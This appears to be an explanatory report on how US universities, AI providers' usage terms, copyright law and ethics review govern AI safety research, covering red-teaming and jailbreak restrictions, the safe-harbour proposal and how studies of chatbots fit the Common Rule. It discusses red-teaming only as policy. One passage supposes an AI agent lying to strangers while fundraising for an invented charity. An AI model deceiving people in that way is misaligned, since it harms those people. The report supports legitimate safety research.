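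Ewart and Nomura, vice presidents at the University of Idaho, went further than that rule. They blocked DeepSeek on all university-managed computers and told every employee, "If you have downloaded DeepSeek, it must be deleted." *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025), an article in the student newspaper, The Argonaut, reports that the security office could previously approve particular research uses. Ewart told the paper that information entered into the online model becomes part of it and that the university then loses control of the data. That is a good reason to block the website, but the risk to Energy Department funding better explains why employees must also delete models that run entirely on campus. The memo still allows limited exceptions with explicit authorisation.

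SUNY chose a narrower rule, with an exception for legitimate research. In a memo, it notes that New York's state ban does not formally cover its devices, but it still directs its state-operated campuses to prohibit DeepSeek on their systems. For the research exception they must create, the campus's vice president for research must approve the need in writing, and its chief information security officer must check that access won't put the network at risk.

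These exceptions matter because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. A laboratory that cannot use them has to do its interpretability and fine-tuning work on weaker models, and its results may not carry over to the models people download. It also cannot check popular Chinese models for hidden behaviour, although suspicion of such behaviour is one reason to restrict them. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier rental example would probably be Chinese, so a ban could stop that study even if the university already had a cloud contract.

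Using models from other Chinese developers may conflict with defence funding rules. Since March 2026, a university may not use Defense Department money for fundamental research that involves collaborating with, or using equipment from, an organisation on any of 13 government lists. According to Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*, the equipment ban applies to individual projects under future awards, not to whole universities. The lists include the Commerce Department's Entity List, to which the government added Zhipu, the developer of the open-weight GLM models, in January 2025. It is unclear whether downloaded weights count as equipment, so a group with defence money would be wise to ask before building a project on them.

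### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, became subject to similar restrictions after it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude. Some compliance teams froze new uses or separated accounts by contract while they waited.

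Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the department later narrowed the announced ban to work on defence contracts. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which funds university research, told contractors to remove Anthropic products by 1 September, and the department as a whole set a deadline of 29 September.

Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) distinguishes the two laws the department relied on. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers defence purchases for national-security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) works through contract clauses that restrict a product's use in carrying out the contract. Contractors bound by those clauses must look for such use and report it within three business days. FASCSA restrictions could cover all federal contracts, but those against Anthropic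 cover only the Defense Department's.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The order still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

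On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse predicted on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. In early December 2026, the FASCSA designation still appeared to be in force for defence contracts.

The legal position of universities is less clear than that of arms manufacturers. Much of their defence research is funded by grants, which do not normally contain the clauses that Mayer Brown describes, so many university projects arguably fall outside the designation. Some universities have not relied on that argument. At the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, Washburn (2026) explains in *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* that the department has prohibited Claude "in connection with DOD funding", but tells researchers that anyone who has or anticipates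 such funding "must stop using any Anthropic AI platform". Read literally, this instruction would prevent a professor with one defence grant from using Claude on a separate project that a private foundation pays for.

The University of Alabama at Birmingham has paused its contract talks with Anthropic because of federal guidance and contract terms that the state requires. Regardless of who funds the research, the university does not approve standalone Claude for its data or machines, and it does not reimburse anyone who buys it. Researchers may still use Claude models inside Microsoft's Copilot, except on projects with defence grants. Copilot is a poor substitute when a safety group needs to test the model itself, because Microsoft's instructions and filters can change how the model answers. A group comparing several companies' models could leave Claude out, but it would then miss one of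 the most capable.

Nebraska and Idaho both turned a restriction on particular money or machines into a much wider rule. The National Academies committee criticised this practice, but there is some reason for it here. Mayer Brown found that agencies and prime contractors were sending out inconsistent forms, some of them broader than the contracts required. Many of the forms cited the federal law against false statements. A university that bans Claude for everyone with defence money can sign such a form with more confidence than one that must trace which student used which account for which project.

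### Protection and delay

The case for careful review is strongest when private data leave the university. If a student uploads participants' interviews to a service that keeps and reuses them, the university may be unable to retrieve them, and the participants bear the harm. Contract review also protects public money, since one unread indemnity clause could cost more than the grant. These risks are good reasons to make a group wait before it sends real users' conversations to a new company.

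The reasons for review are much weaker for a $300 test that sends public benchmark questions to a commercial model. The company learns nothing private and the bill is small, yet under NC State's rule the tool still needs a security assessment. Other universities adjust the review to the risk. Under the University of Missouri System's *Click-Through Agreements*, an agreement can skip legal and insurance review if it costs less than $25,000, needs no signature and involves only the two lowest classes of data. The campus IT office must still approve it and keep a record. Penn State's *Electronic Click-Through Contracts* lists services whose terms all staff may accept themselves. If sensitive data would prevent them from accepting the terms, staff can request a one-time delegation.

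Buying through a standing contract with a large cloud company is faster still, but it steers researchers towards companies the university already works with. A safety group may want to test a new firm's model because nobody outside the firm has examined it, but a new firm is unlikely to have a university contract or a completed security questionnaire.

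## What model providers' terms allow outside testers to do

A university that has signed a contract with a model provider may still not have permission to red-team the model. The contract usually requires the customer to follow the provider's usage policy, which typically bans asking for help with weapons and bypassing the model's refusals, known as jailbreaking. A red-teaming study may need to do both. The provider often can't tell from the prompts alone whether a researcher or a criminal is sending them.

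### Filters, suspensions and lawsuits

A provider's first defence is a filter that blocks a prompt or an answer. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, triggering a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules. But according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), outside testers struggle to tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model refused, or the user interface cut off the answer. A study may therefore conclude that a model is safe when only the filter prevented harmful answers.

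A provider can also suspend the account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers every kind of violation and does not show how many of the users were researchers. One suspension can affect a whole laboratory, because Anthropic forbids banned users to return through another account and forbids others to give them access. For example, a colleague who lends a key to a banned doctoral student also breaks the policy.

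Lawsuits are the least likely response, but they worry university lawyers most. A provider could sue for breach of contract, or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows civil claims against people who use a computer without authorisation or in ways that exceed it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, require arbitration for most disputes but let the company ask a court to stop abuse of its services. Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI company suing a safety researcher, but they note that security researchers have faced CFAA claims and that OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to build its copyright case.

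### The current terms of three providers

The three largest American providers all revised their terms in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's general terms of service for the United States (Google, 2026) date from 30 July.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
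|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Bans jailbreaking without prior authorisation | Bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards; allows evaluation and benchmarking | Bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting outside Google's own testing programmes |
| Extracting how the model works | Bans bypassing restrictions built into its products | Bans reverse engineering and attempts to extract protected reasoning | Bans reverse engineering to obtain trade secrets, except where the law allows it |
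| Training on outputs | Bans training any AI model without prior authorisation | Bans training models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's | Bans developing machine-learning models with AI-generated content |
| Penalties | Warning, slower access, suspension or termination | Loss of access or other penalties, with an appeal | Suspension or deletion of the Google Account, with an appeal |

OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing". Scoring a model on mathematics problems is clearly evaluation, and jailbreaking is clearly circumvention, but many safety studies send a standard list of undisguised harmful requests and count the refusals. These studies don't circumvent anything, yet a cautious reader could call them unsolicited safety testing. They might also break Anthropic's rule, which gives "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as an example of bypassing its guardrails.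 Google's written terms are a little more flexible. In its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the company says it may make exceptions for scientific reasons or where the public benefit is large enough, but it doesn't explain how to ask for one.

Providers ban training on their models' outputs for commercial and safety reasons. Futurism's *Stealing from Thieves* covers Google's complaint in early 2026 about outsiders trying to copy its Gemini models by using the models' answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI argues that a model trained on its models' outputs can gain their capabilities without their safeguards. Academic safety groups train on outputs for other reasons. They may fine-tune a small open-weight model on a larger model's answers to see which habits it picks up, or have a commercial model grade a smaller model's answers and then train the smaller model on the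 grades.

OpenAI's ban extends to labels, scores, rankings and rewards, and to choosing or filtering training data. It applies only if the new model is intended as an alternative to OpenAI's models or services, so it probably doesn't cover a small research model that nobody will use as a chatbot. Publishing the data is riskier, because the ban still applies when somebody later supplies evaluation outputs for the forbidden kind of training. Anthropic's ban has no exception for models that don't compete with its own, so a group that wants to train a detector of harmful text on Claude's answers would apparently need permission. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* allowed such detectors if the customer did not distribute them, which would have been a problem for anyone who meant to publish one.

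Google's rules depend on the product. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, for developers who connect their own software to Gemini, forbid using the service to develop competing models, while Google's general terms forbid using generated content to develop any machine-learning model. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* confirms that the ban on competing models was still in the API terms in 2026. The API terms prevail if the two sets of terms conflict, but a lawyer could also read them as separate bans that both apply.

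Rules against extracting a model's hidden reasoning affect research into whether its stated reasons match its real ones. Some commercial models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and a safety researcher may want to check whether that text contains plans the answer leaves out. OpenAI bans attempts to extract its protected reasoning through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention. A university group can freely read the reasoning text of an open-weight model, but that doesn't show what a commercial model's hidden text contains.

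### The safe-harbour proposal

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre and 22 co-authors, most of them at American universities, asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. Several companies had already made such promises to security researchers, but these mostly covered traditional flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts and did not cover getting a model to produce hate speech or abusive images.

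Longpre and co-authors drew their evidence from a review of seven companies' policies and from informal discussions with one another and their colleagues. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image model reproduced copyrighted images. The artist received no warning or explanation and lost subscriptions worth hundreds of dollars. Only two of the seven companies gave users any reason for enforcement actions, and only three had an appeals process.

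Researchers also described changing their work to avoid trouble. Some delayed a project until someone else had tried something similar, shared findings only with close contacts, or studied milder material, such as text instead of images. The paper acknowledges that its sample is skewed because it leaves out people who never started such research. The sample therefore shows that companies suspended some researchers, but not how many studies the fear of suspension prevented.

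The proposal has two parts. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy. These policies typically require researchers to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or reading their data. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and waive any of its terms that forbid it. The company could not be the sole judge of whether researchers acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves in 2024.

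The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A promise not to sue does not stop an automated system from closing an account, and the study ends without one. Companies would either let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or offer an independently reviewed appeal after a suspension. Under the second option, researchers would register a study beforehand with their names, affiliations, account keys, timetable and the banned topics they intend to test. If the company suspended a registered account, the researcher could appeal and receive a decision in about 30 days.

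Critics could object that protecting outside testers gives abusers an excuse. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were. Anyone who harmed users or broke the disclosure rules would lose it, and illegal acts would remain illegal. Judging people by their conduct works well for protection against lawsuits, where a court can examine that conduct afterwards, but less well for protection against suspensions, because an abuser whose account stays open during a review can keep collecting harmful answers. Registration partly solves this problem, since the company could still immediately suspend any account without a registered study.

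Vetting researchers also costs model providers money. One proposal would pass that work to universities, non-profit groups and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that shares computing power and data with researchers. Each body would approve its own people and be "responsible for any misuse tied to their API keys". Universities would need another internal approval to run the scheme, and they would take on an uncertain liability, which many public universities cannot legally accept.

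Providers also worry that a tester they authorised might expose trade secrets or users' data, or publish material that harms somebody, who then sues the company. The paper argues that disclosure policies already restrict what researchers may publish, but concedes some tension between wider access and enforcing those rules. A company can waive only its own civil claims, so a researcher could still face a lawsuit from somebody else or a criminal charge. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime even for research. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy concerns security flaws and may not cover a study of biased or hateful answers.

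After reading a draft of the paper in January 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors found the scope ambiguous. That promise seems to conflict with the present ban on unsolicited testing, unless OpenAI regards work under its disclosure rules as solicited. The authors found no appeals process at Google in 2024, but Google now has one. Its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, says that users receive a notice of confirmed violations and can appeal if Google restricts their account.

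Companies have mostly chosen instead to have researchers ask permission first. None of the three current policies guarantees that a good-faith researcher's account will stay open or gives an outside reviewer a say in appeals. A company's separate vulnerability disclosure policy may still include a promise not to sue, so it is also worth checking.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. The software that runs a commercial model is usually copyrighted, so researchers feared that getting past a filter or an account block could break this law, even if they copied nothing. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years.

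In June 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, the exemption would have let independent researchers bypass technical measures to test models for bias, harmful answers and similar problems. The panel listed in the Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) included Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, representatives of copyright owners, and HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these requests, supported an exemption similar to the one for security research.

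In October 2024, the government refused to exempt AI security research from section 1201 of the DMCA. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, considered the research important but thought the harm came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. HackerOne says the office found too little evidence that the law had deterred researchers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

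The Copyright Office did not grant researchers an exemption from section 1201, but it did clarify that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate that section, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A court could disagree, but a university lawyer can cite the office's view when assessing the risk. An exemption would not have protected researchers' accounts anyway, because it would have lifted only the copyright claim and left the provider's contract in force.

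The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the current round of requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and requires supporters to file their first comments by 7 December 2026. The office's overview mentions no request about AI research, but it does not list all ten classes. Researchers, including Specter in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, have asked the office to keep the existing exemption for security research. The office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions would last until October 2030.

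### Applying for permission

Researcher-access programmes existed before the safe-harbour proposal. In 2024, OpenAI offered free credits and Anthropic had a limited early-access programme. Longpre and colleagues complained that some applicants never received an answer, and that people who knew company staff seemed to do better. Credits alone do not permit anything that the usage policy forbids.

By late 2026, Anthropic had added the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, which give accepted applicants access with adjusted safeguards for work that its filters would otherwise obstruct. A group measuring whether a model helps people find software flaws might need the first, and a biology uplift study might need the second. Each programme sets its own eligibility criteria. The usage policy does not specify whether the researcher or the university should apply,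 or whether acceptance counts as the "prior authorization" Anthropic requires for jailbreaking, so a red-teaming group would be wise to get that authorisation separately and in writing.

When deciding whether to grant an exception, OpenAI considers who the partner is, what they want to do, which safeguards apply and how they will comply. It may require written terms, which someone with signing authority has to sign if the partner is a university. The exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A co-author at another university may therefore need a separate exception, and the group may have to apply again if an early result suggests a different experiment.

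An individual researcher can often apply faster, and can keep the approval when changing jobs if the agreement is personal. But the researcher then carries the legal risk alone, and students in the group may not be covered. An agreement with the university can include the whole group but requires another contract review. OpenAI's consumer terms also allow the company to move a personal account opened with a university email address into the university's business account, where administrators can read its contents and restrict access.

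### Why university lawyers may refuse

Many researchers rely on providers not to enforce their terms strictly. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and much published red teaming appears to have broken some provider's terms. A university lawyer can't treat this tolerance as permission, because OpenAI and Google both state that they keep their rights even if they don't act on a violation at once. A doctoral student may reasonably risk losing a $20 subscription, but a lawyer who approves a study that violates the terms is agreeing to a planned breach of contract.

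Indemnity clauses make breaching the terms more expensive. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, an organisation must cover the company's costs from third-party claims arising from its use of the service or any violation of the terms. Google asks organisations for a similar promise covering unlawful use and breaches of its terms. Both companies relax this requirement for customers whose legal status limits what they can promise, which may help public universities but usually not private ones. If the company wrongly closes an account, the university can recover little. OpenAI's consumer terms limit its liability to the fees paid in the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater, and Google's general terms set the same limit with a $200 minimum.

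Universities that use OpenAI's API, its service for developers, come under a different agreement, the one for business customers. It also bans reverse engineering, and it bans competing models unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. OpenAI's *Service Terms* promise to protect API customers against claims that the model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A university studying whether a model reproduces copyrighted books after its safeguards fail could therefore lose protection against the infringement claims its study might prompt.

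A provider may allow testing but restrict what testers can publish. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow evaluation but forbid customers from disclosing the output to third parties without Google's written permission. Google exempts a list of models from this rule when customers use them through its enterprise platform. For any other preview model, a research group would need permission before publishing examples of its output in a paper. Restrictions on publication can also endanger a project's export-control exemption.

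Instead of refusing a project, a university's lawyer can ask the provider for written permission, and a company that tolerates the research has some reason to agree. But the request may wait for weeks behind those of larger customers. Longpre and colleagues found that much red teaming had concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could run them locally, without an account that a provider could close. Weaknesses in an open-weight model do not always appear in a commercial one, and commercial services also have filters that the downloaded model lacks. A university that allows only local testing avoids the contract risk, but it leaves testing of the most widely used products to the companies and the testers they choose.

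## When an AI safety study counts as human-subjects research

A group that red-teams a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't need a provider's permission, but it may need the ethics board's approval if it is also studying people. In the United States, that depends on the Common Rule, which covers a project only if it meets two of the rule's definitions.

### The two definitions

The first question is whether a study is research, which the rule, as reproduced by Marshall University, defines as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A group therefore can't avoid review by calling its study an evaluation. A library that tries out a chatbot on ten students to decide whether to buy it is probably not doing research, but a professor is doing research if they run the same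 trial to learn how students in general respond to chatbots.

A federal committee, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), made a similar distinction for AI tools in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It said that collecting data to validate an algorithm is arguably not research if the algorithm will only ever run on that dataset. If the developers mean to apply the algorithm to other people or to future data, the committee thought it should get the same oversight as a new diagnostic test.

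Stanford's *Human Subject* gives the wording of the second definition. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator, who may be a professional or a student, does either of two things in the course of research:

- "obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the individual", and then uses, studies or analyses them; or
- "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens".

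Some of these terms are broader than they look. Interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject, so an online questionnaire counts. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for the research, such as giving half of a website's users a more flattering chatbot. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or would publish it. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is.

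### Who has to follow the rule

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, so it usually does not apply to a safety project funded by a private foundation. Most universities still require ethics review of all their research with people, though some apply lighter rules of their own to low-risk work without federal funding. State law can also extend the federal requirements, as Maryland's does to all human-subjects research in the state.

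The Common Rule did not change between January 2025 and early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), updated in April, still describes the version that universities have had to follow since January 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it is "considering revising" the rule, for example by widening exemptions for low-risk research and making the review of trivial changes to a study more flexible.

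*Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, reported in September that HHS also wants to redefine "undue influence". That could affect how much researchers may pay people for unpleasant work such as red teaming. HHS had not yet published a proposal. On 4 December, the White House's list of rules awaiting its review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, had 187 entries, none of them a revision of the Common Rule. Major proposals normally go through that review before publication, so researchers planning a study for early 2027 should assume the present rule will still apply.

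Ethics boards now have fewer sources of advice on hard cases. HHS ended its advisory committee SACHRP on 31 March 2025, according to its page *SACHRP Committee*. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimates that the HHS office overseeing ethics boards had about 10 staff after the spring 2025 cuts, compared with about 40 at full strength. HHS dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote, that July, after six months in the job. Defino (2025) reports in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that Klote had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for someone to study problems with the 2018 revision of the Common Rule.

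### Exempt, expedited or full board

If a study meets both definitions, the university assigns it to one of three levels of review.

| Level | What qualifies | Who decides | Time that US universities commonly quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed kinds of low-risk work, such as anonymous surveys and many analyses of existing data | Usually the ethics board's staff | A few days to three weeks |
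| Expedited | Work with no more than minimal risk that is also on a federal list of procedures | One or more experienced board members | Two to six weeks |
| Full board | Other studies with people | A majority vote at a meeting | One to three months |

Minimal risk means that the harm or discomfort a participant can expect is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. The review times are approximate, partly because some universities count only the days a form spends with the board, while others also count the days researchers take to answer its questions. Full-board review is slowest mainly because many boards meet only once or twice a month, and a study that needs changes may have to wait for another meeting. The National Academies committee's invented robotics case takes four months, which would be slow even for a full board.

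The exemption most useful to safety researchers covers "benign behavioral interventions". The participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the procedure must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass them. A 20-minute experiment in which people discuss a tax policy with a chatbot and then report their opinions would probably qualify. If the researchers want to mislead participants about whether they are talking to a machine, the participants must first agree that they may be misled. An experiment that asks people to extract racist abuse from a model is harder to fit under the exemption, because the researchers expect the material to offend.

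Boards must also approve changes to a non-exempt study before researchers make them, unless a participant is in immediate danger. A protocol that names a specific model version may therefore need an amendment when the provider replaces that version. Researchers may avoid this by writing the protocol to cover "commercially available chatbots" and describing the risks in general terms. HHS is considering changes to the review of minor amendments, which could help here more than wider exemptions would.

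### Six kinds of study

The table applies the definitions to six common designs, starting with the one that involves people least.

| Study | Are there human subjects? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A program attacks a model automatically | Usually not | No review |
| Laboratory staff red-team a model | Not if the study is only about the model | No review |
| Paid participants use a model while researchers study what they do | Yes | Exempt if brief and harmless, otherwise expedited or full board |
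| Crowd workers label a model's answers | Boards disagree | No review, or exempt |
| Researchers analyse stored public conversations | Only if the information is both private and identifiable | No review or exempt, occasionally expedited |
| An AI agent emails strangers | Usually, if researchers study the replies | Expedited or full board, with a waiver of consent |

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how companies and academics test models, describes three usual kinds of red team, one of which consists entirely of language models. A study that uses only these automated attacks has no participants, and the ethics board at Teachers College, Columbia University accepts that AI use involving neither a person nor a person's data may not need its oversight. Studies that try to make a model repeat its training data could be an exception. If the model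 produces a named person's medical history, the researchers have arguably obtained identifiable private information, even though they never contacted anyone. But if the text came from a public web page, a board may decide that it was never private.

A doctoral student who spends a week trying to jailbreak a model is an investigator, and the results describe the model. But the student can become a subject if the research question changes. Feffer and colleagues note that some red-team testers with limited time kept attacking the same risk area because harmful answers were easy to get there. A study designed to measure that habit would be about the testers. The ethics board would also want to know whether students could refuse to take part in an experiment run by their supervisor.

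Uplift and persuasion studies with paid participants clearly count as human-subjects research, since researchers assign people to conditions and measure how they perform or what they believe. The level of review they need is less clear. A study of whether a chatbot helps people write better spreadsheets may be exempt. Expedited or full review is more likely if participants discuss their own mental health with an experimental model, or if they could lose a job because of what they reveal.

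Researchers interact with the crowd workers who label answers as harmful or harmless, and obtain information from them. Ethics boards disagree about whether that information is *about* the workers. On a common reading, someone who supplies a judgement about a product or a text is an informant or a temporary worker, not a subject. SACHRP took a broader view when it considered images of faces collected from websites. In its opinion, asking whether identifiable information is really "about" the person was not the intent of the regulation and would needlessly complicate decisions. If boards applied that argument to labelling, more workers would count as subjects.

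The purpose of the labels also matters. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested whether chatbots comfort people instead of giving them the practical help they asked for. The two authors scored 4,134 answers themselves, then recruited two outside raters through the online platform Prolific to score 191 of them. This checked whether people who had not written the scoring guide would apply it in the same way, which could be seen as a test of the guide or of the raters. A department at Ben-Gurion University gave ethics approval for the outside rating, and the raters gave informed consent and earned £9 an hour. The university is in Israel, so the case doesn't show what an American board would require, but it does show that labelling by two people can go through ethics review.

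The case for review is stronger when researchers expect the labels to differ between people. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets and concluded that what counts as harmful depends on choices those people make. A study that records labellers' age, sex or politics and compares their answers is clearly about the labellers. A group that might later want to make such comparisons should ask the board before collecting any data, because boards generally don't approve research retrospectively.

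A researcher who downloads a public collection of chatbot conversations doesn't interact with the users, so the study counts as human-subjects research only if the data are private and identifiable. If the publisher removed names and account details, many boards will find no human subjects. If some users can still be identified, the study may be exempt because the data are publicly available, but boards disagree about what "publicly available" covers. A person who clicked a "share" button to show a conversation to a friend may not have expected a search engine to list it, and users often paste in other people's letters or medical results. If the data were leaked, a board could reasonably treat them as private even though anyone can download them.

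The Congressional Research Service cites commentators who doubt that the current identifiability test protects privacy, since AI makes it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data. The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine the test at least every four years, and SACHRP considered this overdue in 2022. A board may be satisfied once names are removed from a long conversation about somebody's divorce, job and home town, but a capable model could still identify the person.

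**Agents that contact strangers.** Suppose a group gives an AI agent an email account and asks it to raise money for an invented charity, to see whether it lies. The agent writes to real people, and the group analyses their replies. The recipients are probably human subjects, because the group is communicating with them through software, much as it would with an automated survey. They have not agreed to take part, which rules out the exemption for benign interventions. According to the Congressional Research Service, a board may waive informed consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without it. Deceiving people about a charity makes the second condition hard to meet. The group could avoid the problem by having colleagues or paid volunteers play the recipients.

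If a research group has an AI agent write to strangers but discards every reply and studies only what the agent wrote, it can argue that the strangers are not human subjects. Review boards could reach different conclusions, because the definition of a human subject depends on what the investigator learns rather than on whom the experiment might upset. A similar question about strangers and consent arose when University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to argue with unsuspecting Reddit users.

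Across these six designs, the amount of review does not always match the risk. A student who reads violent model output every day for three months may have no ethics review, while a crowd worker who labels 50 polite answers may get a consent form. For health research involving AI, Friesen and colleagues have proposed basing review on risk and uncertainty instead of on whether a project counts as "research". In Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, Friesen concedes that individual boards couldn't make this change because it would have to come from regulators.

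### What boards ask about red teaming

When people other than the researchers do the red teaming, the board's most obvious concern is distress. A participant may have to read, or write, detailed descriptions of violence, abuse or suicide. Boards usually want the consent form to name the kinds of material in plain terms, since "some content may be offensive" doesn't prepare anyone for a description of child abuse. Other common safeguards include:

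- letting participants skip a topic or stop without losing the pay they have earned;
- limiting the length of sessions, and using text or blurred images where the study allows it;
- excluding minors, and screening out people for whom a topic is likely to be especially painful;
- giving everyone a contact for support afterwards.

Some of these safeguards affect the results. If people who dislike violent material drop out, the remaining testers may notice different failures than ordinary users would. Most researchers accept this limitation, but they should report how many people left and when.

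Privacy is harder to protect in a chatbot study than in a questionnaire, because nobody can predict what a participant will type. People trying to manipulate a chatbot often draw on their own lives, and the chatbot's provider may keep the conversation. Boards can require that participants use invented details and that researchers remove personal information before storing or sharing transcripts. If the study touches on self-harm, the board will probably want to know who reads the messages, how quickly, and what that person does if a participant seems to be in danger.

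A university group that plans to release its participants' red-team attacks should also say so in the consent form. Feffer and colleagues describe one company exercise that released 38,961 attacks for others to use. The Common Rule already requires researchers who collect identifiable private information to tell participants whether others may reuse it in future research once identifiers are removed.

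Illegal material is the most serious of the three risks, though probably the rarest. A test of an image model could produce sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess in the United States, and an ethics board cannot exempt anyone from criminal law. The safest design forbids that topic and filters images before any person sees them. The protocol should also list a contact for testers to call if an image gets through, and forbid them to copy it or send it to a colleague as evidence. University lawyers usually need to approve this part, because deleting, keeping or reporting the image can have legal consequences. Less serious cases, such as a participant who mentions using drugs, mainly require confidentiality.

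These protections normally apply only to research subjects. A laboratory whose own students do the red teaming can adopt the same limits and support, but the ethics board usually cannot require it to.

### Advice on AI, from 2022 to 2026

SACHRP's 2022 recommendations were the main federal attempt to explain how the Common Rule applies to AI. The committee thought that existing exemptions covered much AI research, often because it reuses data collected for another purpose. It called much of this exempt work "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in the data. It thought that even research that did need review would probably be minimal-risk and qualify for a waiver of consent.

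SACHRP's more fundamental criticism was that boards count benefits and harms differently. Boards may weigh the benefit of new knowledge to society, but most read the rule as forbidding them to consider long-term harm to groups from the use of that knowledge. A face-recognition study could therefore pass review because it advances science, even though its results might later help someone track a minority. SACHRP asked HHS to reconsider the definitions of "identifiable" and "private" and to set up ways for affected groups to be heard. These recommendations were advisory, and HHS closed the committee without making the changes to the rule that it had proposed.

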